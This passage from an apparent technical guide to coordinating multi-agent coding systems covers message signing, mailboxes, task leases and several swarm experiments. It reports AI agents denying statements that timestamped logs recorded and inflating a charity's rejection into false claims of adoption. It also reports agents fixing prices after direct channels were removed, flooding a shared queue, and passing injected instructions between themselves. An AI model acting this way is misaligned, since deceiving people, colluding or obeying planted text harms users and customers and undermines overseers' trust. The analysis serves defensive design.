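The two agents also compute a shared secret entirely from values they send each other, so an eavesdropper could compute it too unless something else encrypts the exchange. A full specification could probably fix both problems easily.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not prove that:

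- the statement is true, since A may have run half the tests, or none, before signing that they pass;
- a particular model wrote it, since the developer may have replaced A's model last week or typed the line herself;
- nobody manipulated the author, since A may have read a comment in the code that told AI agents to report success;
- only one party has the key, since a thief can sign with a stolen copy.

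Zou and colleagues make a stronger claim for InterSAGE. They argue that if a log entry has a valid signature and the agent's card passes verification, the named agent performed the recorded action and can't deny it. This depends on their assumptions that the registry is honest and that nobody has compromised the kernel. If the kernel were compromised, an entry could describe something that never happened.

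The design by Zou and colleagues also doesn't cover prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a model treats as an instruction. They regard an agent's misuse of its legitimate permissions as a failure of the model, not the protocol. This division is reasonable, but C still can't tell an honest report from a manipulated one by checking signatures.

A signature also can't show which of two copies of B made it if the copies share a key. Ed25519 derives the nonce r from the key and the message, so both copies produce identical signatures when they sign the same text.

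### Why it matters who holds the key

A language model produces text, and the harness usually does the signing, which keeps the private key out of the model's context. A key in the context would end up in transcripts, and anyone who could trick the model into repeating its context would have the key.

A's signature is therefore evidence about A's harness. The developer controls the harness and can sign as A without calling a model. An intruder who takes over her machine can do the same. This is why the OpenLife agents could not rely on signing keys alone to rule out a person posing as an agent.

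An attacker who manipulates agent A's model can get a message signed without stealing the key. If he gets A to write "tests pass", the harness will sign that line as it signs everything else A writes. Keeping the key away from the model still limits the damage, because the attacker has no key to use once the manipulation ends.

A developer can get much better evidence by having the harness sign its own record of the tests it runs for A. The record would state that a certain test command ran on commit X at 14:00 and reported no failures, and the model couldn't alter it by describing the result differently. InterSAGE's log entries work this way, since they contain the tool call and its result. The model could still mislead C by weakening the tests or running only the easy ones, but C could see from the record which command ran on which commit and inspect the tests itself.

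A, B and C may not need to sign their messages while they stay inside one harness, because the software that delivers a message can stamp the sender's name on it. Signatures become useful once a message leaves the harness, or when someone who doesn't trust the harness has to check the message later.

### Hardware attestation and key rotation

Hardware attestation is one of two common remedies for these gaps. It uses a secure enclave, a part of a processor designed so that even the machine's administrator can't read its contents. The processor hashes the program it loads into the enclave and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. An outsider can check this signature and compare the hash with that of the harness's published code.

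If the harness creates A's private key inside the enclave and never releases it, the outsider has good reason to think that nobody has copied the key. If the published code has no function for signing text typed by a person, attestation also makes it unlikely that the developer wrote the line herself.

InterSAGE has three ways to protect an agent's key: a file with restricted access, for testing; the operating system's key store, for ordinary use; and an enclave, which is the strongest. The agent's signatures look the same in all three cases, so the recipient has to find out separately how well the key is protected.

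Attestation is less help in identifying the model. When an agent calls a model on another company's servers, as many do, the hash covers the calling program but not the model. The code hash in an InterSAGE card has the same limitation, and the registry checks that hash only when it issues the card. To fix this, the company that runs the model would have to attest its own servers. Even then, the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody extracts keys from the hardware, a risk that Zou and colleagues leave to other safeguards.

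Key rotation, the regular replacement of keys, limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. If someone copies B's key in March and the developer replaces it in April, the thief can't sign with the new key unless he still has access to the machine. Other parties need to learn that the new key belongs to B and that they should stop accepting the old one.

Web Bot Auth handles key changes well because the address stays the same, but it cannot revoke a stolen key immediately. The provider can only remove the key from its published list, and each website keeps accepting it until its saved copy of the list expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. InterSAGE is stricter, at least as described. When an agent changes its key, the registry revokes the old card and the agent's open sessions end.

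After rotation, the developer still has to decide what to do about signatures from before the theft. The thief can use March's key to sign a commit and date it February. If she rejects everything signed with the key, she also throws out B's genuine work. She can tell B's work from the thief's only if someone other than B, such as the company that hosts the repository, recorded when each signature arrived.

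Neither remedy helps when an agent has been manipulated or has written something false. If A reads a planted comment and then writes a false line, an unmodified harness running in an enclave with a new key will still sign it. All the cryptographic checks will succeed, and C can discover the error only by rerunning the tests or reading the harness's record of them.

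## Mailboxes and message boards

Agent B is about to replace the rounding function in the billing program and can't tell why it was written that way. The signature on the commit shows that agent A wrote it, so B knows whom to ask. But A may be halfway through a long test run, or may have no active session.

### Calls, files, mailboxes and boards

In a direct call, one program sends a request to another and waits for the answer, so agent B would sit idle until agent A was free. A shared file, such as the agents' progress file, doesn't make B wait. But nothing prompts A to look there, and agent C may overwrite B's question before A sees it.

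A mailbox holds messages addressed to one party, which can read them later. B leaves its question there and keeps working on the crash on empty orders. A message board holds messages that many parties can read and write. If B posts its question on a board, C can answer it, and an agent that joins next month can look it up. But every agent has to read or skip past questions meant for others.

Both ideas are about fifty years old. In the actor model, which Carl Hewitt and two colleagues proposed in 1973, a program consists of actors that affect one another only by sending messages. An actor doesn't wait for a reply, and it can send messages only to actors whose addresses it has. Blackboard systems used a shared store instead. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program from Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, had separate modules for syllables, words and phrases, which posted hypotheses on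 the blackboard for other modules to build on.

Those modules exchanged data in fixed formats. Language models exchange ordinary prose, so they can send each other almost any request, but they can also mistake information in a message for an instruction.

### One message from B to A

Suppose B writes, "Why does the rounding function treat refunds separately? I want to replace it." The letter goes through six steps:

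1. B addresses the letter, either to A by name or to a role such as "whoever maintains the tax code". A letter to a role still arrives if the developer has replaced A, but the successor may not know the answer.
2. The harness fills in the sender field, or B's model does, in which case the name is easy to fake.
3. The mail program stores the letter in A's mailbox and tells B that it has done so.
4. A's harness puts the letter into A's context, perhaps at the start of a session or between two tool calls. Until then A doesn't know about it.
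5. The harness or A itself sends an acknowledgement. An automatic one shows only that the text reached A's context. One that A sends deliberately is slightly better evidence that A took notice.
6. A replies, and the reply includes the ID of B's letter. By now B may be in a new session with no memory of having asked, and "because of the French customers" means nothing without the question.

### Lost, repeated and outdated messages

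Suppose B hears nothing for an hour. The letter or A's acknowledgement may have been lost, the letter perhaps in a crash, or A may be slow. B can't tell which, so the usual remedy is to send the letter again, and A will sometimes get it twice.

Reading a question twice does no harm, but repeating an action can. Suppose A's letter asks B to refund the customers who paid tax twice. B pays the refunds, then crashes before it can mark the letter as read. In its next session, B finds the letter unread and pays them all again. To prevent this, B can attach the letter's ID to each refund, and the payment system can reject a second refund to the same customer under that ID. This makes the refund idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once.

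A message can also arrive intact but be out of date by the time someone reads it. If B changes the tax code after A reports that the tests pass, C may rely on that report and release a broken program. The report should therefore name the tested commit, not just the branch.

Requests go out of date too. If A tells B, "Leave the tax code alone until I've finished," and A's session ends before it can report back, B is held up indefinitely. An expiry time in the letter would fix this, and claims on tasks often have one for the same reason.

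### Mail rules that the harness enforces

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that builds many of these rules into the software instead of leaving them to the model. The harness is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and keeps the agents' work, mail and permissions in Git.

An L3M address has up to five fields: a worktree (a working copy of a repository), an agent's name, a branch, a repository and a human. The sender puts a star on exactly one field to mark who must handle the letter. The other fields are hints and can stay blank. For example, a letter addressed to `human:bob* branch:fix` goes to Bob, and the hint shows that it concerns the `fix` branch.

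The star can go only on an agent in the system's ledger or on a registered human, because the harness must be able to guarantee that there is a reader, and a branch can't read mail. Eisenach and colleagues plan to allow letters to branches and repositories once agents can subscribe to them.

The tool for sending mail doesn't let an agent set the letter's sender field. The harness fills in that field, along with the letter's ID and the time, so one agent can't pose as another there. The letter also carries a return address with the same five fields. The harness overwrites the worktree and agent fields, which it can check, and rejects an incorrect entry for the human when it can detect the error. It passes on the branch and repository as hints.

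A letter takes up one line of the inbox file and can't contain a line break. Without this rule, B could end its own letter early and add a second one that appeared to come from A.

Each agent also has a grant, a record of what it may do, which lists the inboxes it can write to. By default, an agent can write to the agents above it in the tree and to those below it (the ones it started, and any that they started in turn), but not to its siblings. If a lead agent had started A, B and C, then B would have to ask the lead to pass on a question to A about the rounding function, unless B's grant included A's inbox.

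This detour uses some of the lead's context on a question that doesn't concern it, but an attacker who gains control of B can't write directly to A and C. For three agents repairing one program, I expect the developer would want the extra grants because the agents' work overlaps. The default makes more sense for agents that read web pages or mail from strangers.

An arriving letter wakes a sleeping recipient. A small program called a hook, which the recipient can write for itself, then shows the letter to the model, dismisses it, forwards it or answers it automatically. The harness never sends an automatic reply to a reply, which stops two agents from answering each other forever. Reading a letter adds a read mark, and the sender can ask the harness to wake it when that mark appears.

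To write to another group of agents, perhaps on a different machine, an agent with the right permission puts a letter in its own outbox. Only a separate "postmaster" can send it on, and only to destinations that a human has listed. When two copies of an inbox have changed separately, the harness merges them by keeping every letter found in either, so identical copies of a letter that arrive by two routes should appear as one.

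L3M doesn't fully solve the refund problem. It records each action before starting it, so it can restore a conversation after a crash. But paying a refund and recording the result are still separate operations. If the harness crashes between them, its records don't show whether the customer has the money, so it needs the payment system to recognise a repeated request.

Eisenach and colleagues prove some of the mail rules as theorems about the code, for instance that merging inboxes never creates a letter. Their benchmark compares how many coding tasks agents complete with different tools and levels of review, but they don't test whether mail helps agents work together.

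### Mail tools in practical use

*MCP Agent Mail* is an open-source server that lets coding agents from different companies, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, send each other mail. Each agent registers under a name like GreenCastle. The server files one copy of a message in the sender's outbox and one in each recipient's inbox, and keeps the copies in Git so that people can read the history. It records when each recipient read a message and, separately, when the recipient acknowledged it.

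Agents call a tool to check their inboxes, so B's question may wait until A checks. When a model sends a message, it supplies the sender's name as an argument, whereas L3M doesn't let the model choose that name. The server has registration tokens that tie a name to an agent. An agent needs one to read an inbox or approve a contact, unless it has already proved its identity in that session.

The rules about who can write to whom are looser than L3M's. By default, an agent can write to another in the same project if they share a conversation, have been in touch recently or have reserved overlapping files. Otherwise, the sender first has to send a contact request. A and B probably wouldn't need one because they work on the same function.

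Even this was too much friction for some users. Other developers removed contact requests in their fork, or separate version, of *MCP Agent Mail*, and they present this as an improvement.

Steve Yegge's Gas Town, a system for managing many coding agents, uses mail mainly to pass finished work from one agent to the next. Its "polecats" write code, a "witness" supervises them and a "refinery" merges their branches. When a polecat finishes, the witness receives a message headed POLECAT_DONE, checks the work and sends MERGE_READY to the refinery. The refinery merges the branch and replies with MERGED. The witness deletes the polecat's working copy only after receiving this reply. If the branch conflicts with the main one, the refinery sends a message listing the conflicting files and the steps for updating the branch.

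This order makes a lost message fairly harmless. If MERGED never arrives, an unneeded copy stays on disk. A mistaken or forged MERGED is more dangerous, because it could lead the witness to delete unfinished work unless the witness first looks up the merge commit named in the message.

In Gas Town, each witness regularly sends a message to a supervisor called the deacon. If the deacon doesn't acknowledge it, the witness reports this to the "mayor", the agent at the top.

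Many addresses in Gas Town are roles, so a message to a project's witness reaches whichever session has that job. According to the Gas Town reference, an agent whose context is filling up mails itself a handoff note before its manager replaces its session with a new one. *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, an outside reader's notes, describes each session loading its pending mail when it starts.

The Gas Town README describes a command called "seance", which finds earlier sessions in the logs and lets a new session ask them about their decisions. If A's session had ended, B might be able to get its answer this way.

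### Chat and email in the AI Village

These documents describe how mail should work. In the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, agents have used such channels for months. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, is an outside observer's account of the project. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day and grew to 27 running for eight. The agents have a group chat, email, shared documents and their own computers, and they pursue goals such as raising money or reducing global poverty.

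The agents post too much. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the "path of least resistance is to keep posting". In one discussion, the agents planned a scavenger hunt for humans and praised each other's additions. Within five minutes, the plan included buried time capsules on several continents, environmental sensors and a schedule covering 24 time zones. Kozobarich points out that each addition made sense given the one before.

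The agents also write far more than they reread. They leave handoff notes and lessons for future sessions, then learn the same lessons again. They write guides for newcomers but don't tell the newcomers where to find them. A search tool for the Village's history didn't fix this. A mailbox at least delivers a message to a particular reader, which an archive can't do by itself.

In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat that it was one of them. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed, but Sonnet denied having said it, even after another agent produced the timestamped logs. Some agents couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading "unverified information". The group ended up disbelieving the chat's record of who said what, although it was correct.

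False claims also reached people outside the Village. The agents built a tool to check whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded it in memory as evidence that the tool was useful, and later told other people that the charity was using the tool to check over 100 million potential beneficiaries. Each agent that read the memory could pass on a slightly stronger version, and nobody checked the original reply.

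Kozobarich calls the Village a field site, not a controlled experiment, so these episodes don't show how common such failures are. Anthropic tested a related problem more systematically. It divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, so they needed to share what each knew privately. The agents could tell each other everything in a discussion, but this didn't ensure a correct choice. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases and groups running the other models in 17% to 36%, although one agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

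### What a message costs its reader

Every message an agent reads takes up room in its context. Suppose 30 agents each post ten messages of 200 tokens (words or word fragments) to a shared board. The board then holds 60,000 tokens, and if every agent reads everything, they process 1.8 million tokens between them. With 60 agents, the total would be four times as large. If each message went to a single mailbox instead, the original 30 agents would read only 60,000 tokens in total.

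For people, a meeting often takes little effort compared with the work it saves. Anthropic suggests that this doesn't hold for agents, because passing on context takes them about as much effort as acting on it. The mail tools therefore offer ways to limit what reaches the model. *MCP Agent Mail* lets an agent fetch only urgent messages, leave out message bodies or ask for a summary of a conversation. L3M's hooks can dismiss a letter before it reaches the model.

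The mail tools themselves take up context, because the model has to read their descriptions. The fork of *MCP Agent Mail* claims to cut token use by about 65% by starting with 10 tools instead of 27.

A board can still be worth using. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working alone found 21 using 6.5 million. But the agents working alone were restricted to particular directories, and about half of the forum group's flaws were elsewhere. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The forum agents built their own tools and specialised, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the forum may have improved the variety of flaws found more than the efficiency of the search.

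A more serious problem is that mail can spread a prompt injection from one agent to another. Suppose a stranger uses a bug report to tell AI agents to delete the tax tests, and A repeats this instruction in a letter to B. B is more likely to comply because the sender field correctly lists A.

Messages from humans have a similar weakness. When a person writes to agents through the web page of *MCP Agent Mail*, the server adds a preamble with an instruction to put the request ahead of all other work. Any agent could copy that preamble into an ordinary message, so a recipient should check the sender field before obeying it.

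Eisenach and colleagues assume that some planted instructions will succeed. L3M's grants limit what a manipulated agent can do, though it can still do damage within its grant. They also describe a way to keep text that may contain such instructions away from an agent with real permissions. A program gives a bug report to a fresh subagent that cannot access the network or the project's files, along with one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in the tax code. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats anything else as "unclear".

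A choice among three words carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, so the stranger can cause a wrong answer but can't pass A the instruction to delete the tests. This assumes that nothing else about the call, such as how long it takes, reveals more. Limiting the reply to three words also doesn't protect A if A opens the bug report itself.

### Closing a channel

Messages can spread bad instructions or help agents conspire, and an experiment by Anthropic suggests that stopping agents from communicating is harder than it sounds. Three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

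Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for a product, charge 14 and share the customers equally. A seller that drops its price to 13.99 gets all the customers and almost triples its profit until the others follow. If the sellers keep undercutting one another, the price should fall close to 10.

When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one offered to "coordinate who covers which niches". By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

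Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. The board showed each seller when another had cut its price, so they didn't need to talk. A seller that expects its rivals to match a cut immediately has little reason to make one. Similar models may also arrive at the same strategy independently, just as many of Anthropic's agents chose the same branch name.

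Anthropic calls this collusion too, but its account doesn't include how far above the wholesale price the agents stayed. The margin matters because fierce competition would also produce identical prices, but lower ones. If the prices stayed high, closing the private channel stopped the explicit deals without protecting customers. It also removed the best evidence, the agents' messages, and left investigators with only the prices. Closing the listings board as well would stop buyers from comparing offers.

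Cutting off communication can also cause problems. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million. Agents may also build their own communication channel, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

A designer can sometimes narrow a channel instead of closing it. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of two agents, one that can read a company's private source code and one that can search the web. The private agent sends the researcher a question by mail, and the researcher mails back a summary. If the private agent's messages always total k bytes, they prove that

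I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

Here S is the source code, M is the private agent's mail, E is everything the researcher sends out, and Z is the public information it uses. I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and H measures how much information the mail can contain. The first step holds because the researcher can't reveal more about the code than it learned from the mail, and the last because a byte is eight bits. So 100 bytes of mail can leak at most 800 bits about the code, however many web pages the researcher visits.

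The proof works only if mail is the only route between the two agents. Shared files and the timing and number of letters all have to count towards the limit, which L3M doesn't yet enforce. The listings board in the pricing game was a route outside the mail. The billing agents have several, because A, B and C can read each other's commit messages, branch names and code comments. If A copies a planted instruction into a comment, B may find the instruction the next time it opens the file.

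## Task ownership: claims, leases and roles

Mail lets B ask A about the rounding function, but it doesn't settle which of them should rewrite it. If both write "I'll take the tax fault" at the same moment, each letter arrives after the other agent has started. The developer needs a rule that gives the job to one agent and a way to reassign it if that agent stops working.

### Right, duty and access

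"Owner" can mean three things. An agent may have the exclusive right to work on a task, so the others should leave it alone. It may have a duty to see the task finished, which includes asking for help or reporting that it is stuck. Or it may control access to the task's files, so the others can't change them.

An agent often has one of these without the others. Suppose A claims the tax fault and then its session ends. B and C still stay away because of the claim, but no running agent has a duty to finish the job. If the developer instead makes C responsible for correct invoices, C can leave all the repairs to A and B, so it has a duty without an exclusive right to anything. If the harness lets only B write to the tax file, A can claim the tax fault but can't fix it unless B applies A's changes.

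A claim is usually a line in a list, and it works only if the other agents read the list and respect it. Access control stops even agents that ignore the list. Duty is the hardest of the three to build into software, because a program can check whether an agent has changed a file but can't easily check whether it has avoided the difficult part of the job.

### Announcements, assignments and claims

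One way to choose an owner is to ask for offers. Reid Smith's Contract Net protocol, which he published in 1980, does this for a network of computers that have to share out work. The computer with a task to give away is the manager, and the one that takes it on is the contractor. For the tax fault, with a lead agent as manager, it would work like this:

1. The lead announces the task, says what an agent needs in order to qualify, and sets a deadline for bids.
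2. A replies that it has already read the tax code and expects to need 20 minutes. B has not read it and bids 40. C is busy and doesn't answer.
3. The lead compares the bids and awards the task to A.
4. A does the work and reports the result. If the job turns out to be large, A can announce parts of it and become a manager itself.

Bidding is useful when the agents know things about themselves that the lead doesn't. A, B and C run the same model, so if they have just started with the same instructions, their bids will probably be nearly identical and the lead will learn very little from them. After a day's work they have read different files, and their bids become more informative. But a bid is only a prediction, so an overconfident model will win tasks it can't finish unless the lead compares past bids with results.

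A coordinator can skip the bids and assign each task directly. This takes fewer messages, and because the coordinator sees the whole list, it can give two related faults to the same agent. But it has to understand the work well enough to divide it, and the other agents have to wait if it is slow. In Anthropic's agent teams in Claude Code, the coordinator is the lead session, which starts the teammates. Anthropic also advises giving each teammate different files, which divides the code as well as the tasks.

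In the third arrangement, agents take items from a shared list. Nobody has to plan the whole job in advance, and a free agent can start at once. But the agents need a reliable way to stop two of them from taking the same item, and they decide for themselves which items to avoid.

### A lease with a number

A claim without a time limit lasts forever if the agent that made it crashes. A lease solves this because it expires unless somebody renews it. Suppose a small program, the register, records every lease in the billing project and gives each new one a higher number, or token, than the last:

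1. At 10:00, A claims the tax fault for 30 minutes and gets token 7.
2. A's test run hangs, and A does nothing more. The lease expires at 10:30.
3. At 10:31, B claims the same task and gets token 8.
4. At 10:41, A's test run finally ends. A tries to send its changes to the repository with token 7, and the repository refuses them because 7 is older than 8.

Engineers call this number a fencing token. Without it, A's late changes could overwrite B's. Having A check the clock before it writes wouldn't be enough, since A could check at 10:29, stall, and write at 10:41. Language models are also bad at noticing delays. Carlini reports that Claude "can't tell time" and, left alone, would spend hours running tests instead of making progress.

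For step 4 to work, the repository has to detect that token 8 has been issued. It could check the register before every write. It could also store the highest token it has received, which is easier but doesn't always work. If B hasn't sent anything by 10:41, the repository has received no token above 7 and accepts A's changes. B is then working from an old copy of the tax code without knowing it.

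Git doesn't check tokens by itself. It rejects A's changes if somebody else has updated the same branch since A last did, but A can merge the new version and try again. The developer would have to add a script on the server that compares the tokens. Any other system A can affect needs a similar check. If the job included refunds, the payment system would also have to reject token 7, or A might refund customers whom B had already refunded.

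The length of the lease is a trade-off. If A crashes just after 10:00, nobody works on the tax fault for half an hour. A five-minute lease would shorten the wait, but an agent in the middle of a 20-minute test run would lose its task unless something renewed the lease. The harness can renew it automatically, but then a model that is making no progress keeps the task for as long as the harness runs. If the model has to request each renewal, it may fail to do so. The harness could instead renew only after some sign of progress, such as a new test result, although an agent can run many tests without getting closer to a fix.

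An expired lease also looks the same whether A abandoned the task or finished it without reporting back. The register therefore needs a separate entry for completed tasks, as Sarkar's simulation of 32 agents showed.

### Lock files in the compiler project

In the C compiler project that Carlini described in February 2026, agents claimed tasks themselves. The project had no coordinating agent and no channel for messages, and each agent usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. To claim it, the agent wrote a file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to the `current_tasks` folder and sent it to the shared repository. When it finished, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, sent back the result and deleted the file.

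Git determined which agent's claim succeeded. If two agents create the same file at once, the server accepts the first version to arrive and rejects the second, because the second agent's copy of the repository is now out of date. When that agent updates its copy, it finds the other's claim and has to choose something else.

This depends on both agents using the same filename. If A claims `tax_rounding.txt` and B claims `wrong_vat_total.txt`, Git accepts both files because their names differ, and both agents fix the same fault. A list of tasks with fixed names would prevent this. The failing tests probably helped the compiler agents in much the same way, since each test already had a name.

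The lock files, as Carlini describes them, had no expiry time. In one case, an agent accidentally killed its own process and ended the loop that would have started its next session. If an agent stops this way while it holds a task, its lock file stays in the folder until another agent or a person decides that the task has been abandoned.

When the agents all got stuck on the same fault in the Linux kernel, more locks wouldn't have helped, because there was only one visible task to lock. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to work, the fault had to involve the selected files. Different agents got different selections, which gave them separate tasks to own.

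Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together. Each file worked when the new compiler compiled it but not the other, so an agent responsible for one of them would have found nothing wrong. The project needed further tests to search for such pairs.

Carlini also gave some agents standing roles instead of single tasks. One merged duplicate code, because language models often reimplement existing functions. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of its output, the design and the documentation. These roles don't carry exclusive rights to any code, since the agent that removes duplicates has to edit code that others wrote.

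The result was a compiler of about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000 in model fees. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but it still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux, and the code it generated ran slowly. In a review cited in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, compares it to a competent textbook implementation. This is good evidence that simple claims can support a large project when the tests are strong, but it doesn't show how much the claims contributed, because Carlini didn't run the project without them.

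### What went wrong with Cursor's locks

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had more trouble with a similar system. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes agents of equal status that used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and update its status. A lock was meant to keep two agents from taking the same task.

Agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Some failed while holding a lock, some tried to acquire one they already had, and some changed the shared file without a lock. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

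Leases would have dealt with the forgotten locks and the failed agents, and a register that refused unauthorised writes would have dealt with the agents that skipped the lock, but neither would have fixed the waiting. Suppose each job takes an hour and the agent needs the same lock for 20 minutes of it. Then only three jobs can finish per hour, however many agents there are. If each agent needs the lock for a share *f* of its working time, the group can't do the work of more than 1/*f* agents. If the lock was the main limit at Cursor, a throughput of two or three agents means that each agent held it for between a third and a half of its working time. An agent should only need to lock the task list for a second or so, long enough to write down a claim.

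Cursor replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, so agents can no longer forget to release one. An agent can read the shared file at any time, but its write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. Suppose agents A and B both read version 12 of the task list. B claims the tax fault, which creates version 13. When A tries to claim the same fault, its write fails because it is based on version 12, so A reads the list again and claims a different task.

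Lin calls this simpler and more robust, but it exposed a different problem. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work, and the project went on for long periods without progress.

Cursor then divided the roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task and submits its changes without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Willison (2026), commenting on Lin's account, compares the use of planners and workers to Claude Code's use of subagents.

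According to Lin, this solved most coordination problems. Hundreds of workers sent changes to the same branch with few conflicts. In close to a week, the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. In another project, they spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one framework to another. Lin says the result still needed careful review.

The change of roles is a plausible cause of the improvement, but Lin doesn't report a controlled comparison. Cursor also experimented with prompts, which Lin considers more important than the harness or the models. A program's length is also weak evidence of its quality, since agents that duplicate each other's functions write more lines.

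More structure didn't always help. Cursor added an "integrator" to check quality and resolve conflicts, then removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. The workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. When a single agent has to approve every change, the others have to wait for it, as they would for a shared lock.

### Assigned areas and free choice

One of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, a search for security flaws, compared agents that each had an assigned area with a swarm of 45 that could look anywhere. Every agent in the swarm got the same prompt, its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and access to the shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter decided which flaws were new and real.

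With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The swarm also used about a third as many tokens per flaw, but that advantage came largely from directories outside the independent agents' areas.

So the headline numbers mostly reflect where the agents could look. Free choice helps a developer who wants to find as many flaws as possible, because the swarm can search wherever flaws are easiest to find. It helps less if she needs to know that somebody has checked the payment code. The swarm missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Chance could explain some of this, since two searches of a large program rarely find the same things. But an agent assigned to an unpromising directory will at least search it.

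The choice of model also affected the results. A coordinating swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws. Anthropic expects specialised, coordinating agents to outperform uncoordinated search in future, but this experiment doesn't show that they outperform it at equal cost on the same code.

The search was an easy case for shared work because the agents hardly depended on each other. If one missed a flaw, the others could still find theirs.

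### Eighty agents and a game

In a harder test, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared repository. Anthropic told some swarms only to form teams and work together, and gave others a list of teams, such as programming and play testing. In the rest, one agent was the CEO and the others had to take assignments from it.

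Anthropic measured how many of the agents' pull requests ended up in the main version of the game, and how much the agents worked on the same files. For the second measure, take the share of a file that other agents wrote. If agent *i* wrote a share *p* of file *f*, the others wrote 1 − *p*. The agent's score is the average of this over all its files, with more weight on the files it wrote more of:

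sharingᵢ = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

If A wrote all of the tax file and 20% of the orders file, its score is (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.13. The tax file has five times the weight of the orders file, so writing a small part of somebody else's file doesn't make A look like a close collaborator. An agent that never touches a shared file scores zero.

Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but rarely managed to combine their changes. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of pull requests merged fell steeply as the swarms grew.

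Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, mainly because they hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all of each of its files, so its changes rarely conflicted with another agent's. Sonnet 5 was the only model tested that merged a high share of its changes while also working on shared files, though its sharing score was high only relative to the other models' scores.

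None of this produced a good game. The games didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were hard to understand, and they were very difficult to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste and their need for human direction. The measures describe how the agents worked, so a high score on both didn't guarantee a product that anyone would want. The sharing score also doesn't distinguish help from interference, so A's score rises when B rewrites half of A's file against A's wishes.

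The CEO and the assigned teams made little difference, which seems to contradict Cursor's experience with planners. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's experiments, argues that the CEO was only a role label in a prompt, with no authoritative task list and no power to cancel work or manage a budget. On this view, a coordinator works when the software around the agents gives it control that the other agents can't override.

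This is probably part of the explanation, but Cursor's roles also relied heavily on prompts. Two other differences may matter as much. Cursor's workers received separate tasks and didn't have to deal with one another, whereas Anthropic's agents still had to agree on a design. A web browser also has published standards, so a planner can break the work into tasks with clear endings, but nobody can give a worker a test for whether a game is fun. Anthropic's result therefore shows that naming a CEO isn't enough, but not how well a coordinator with real control would have done.

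### A queue that nobody managed

Sometimes agents compete for capacity instead of a task. Anthropic's agents flooded their shared job system using background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, which is more than 20,000 requests per accepted job.

A program that sends 30 requests a second makes 108,000 an hour, so one program would reach 2.4 million requests in about 22 hours, and 30 programs would reach it in less than an hour. No agent had to be malicious for this to happen. If places go to whoever asks at the right moment, an agent that asks less often than its rivals will get fewer of them, and every agent running the same model is likely to reach that conclusion.

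The acceptance rate doesn't show how many jobs the flood of requests prevented. If the system had room for only 117 jobs, orderly agents would also have run 117, but with only 117 requests, avoiding a load that could have slowed or crashed a real server.

Exclusive rights can help here if they apply to places in the queue. Suppose each billing agent gets a ticket when it asks to run the tests, and the server calls the tickets in order. Asking again doesn't move an agent up the queue, so A has no reason to ask 30 times a second. The server also needs to limit tickets per agent, or A could request a thousand.

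Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on such rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. The *Truce* commentary instead recommends limits built into the system, such as a request quota and a required wait between requests. This seems the better choice for a shared server, because a rule the server enforces still applies to a new agent that hasn't read the forum.

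### Three languages for one backend

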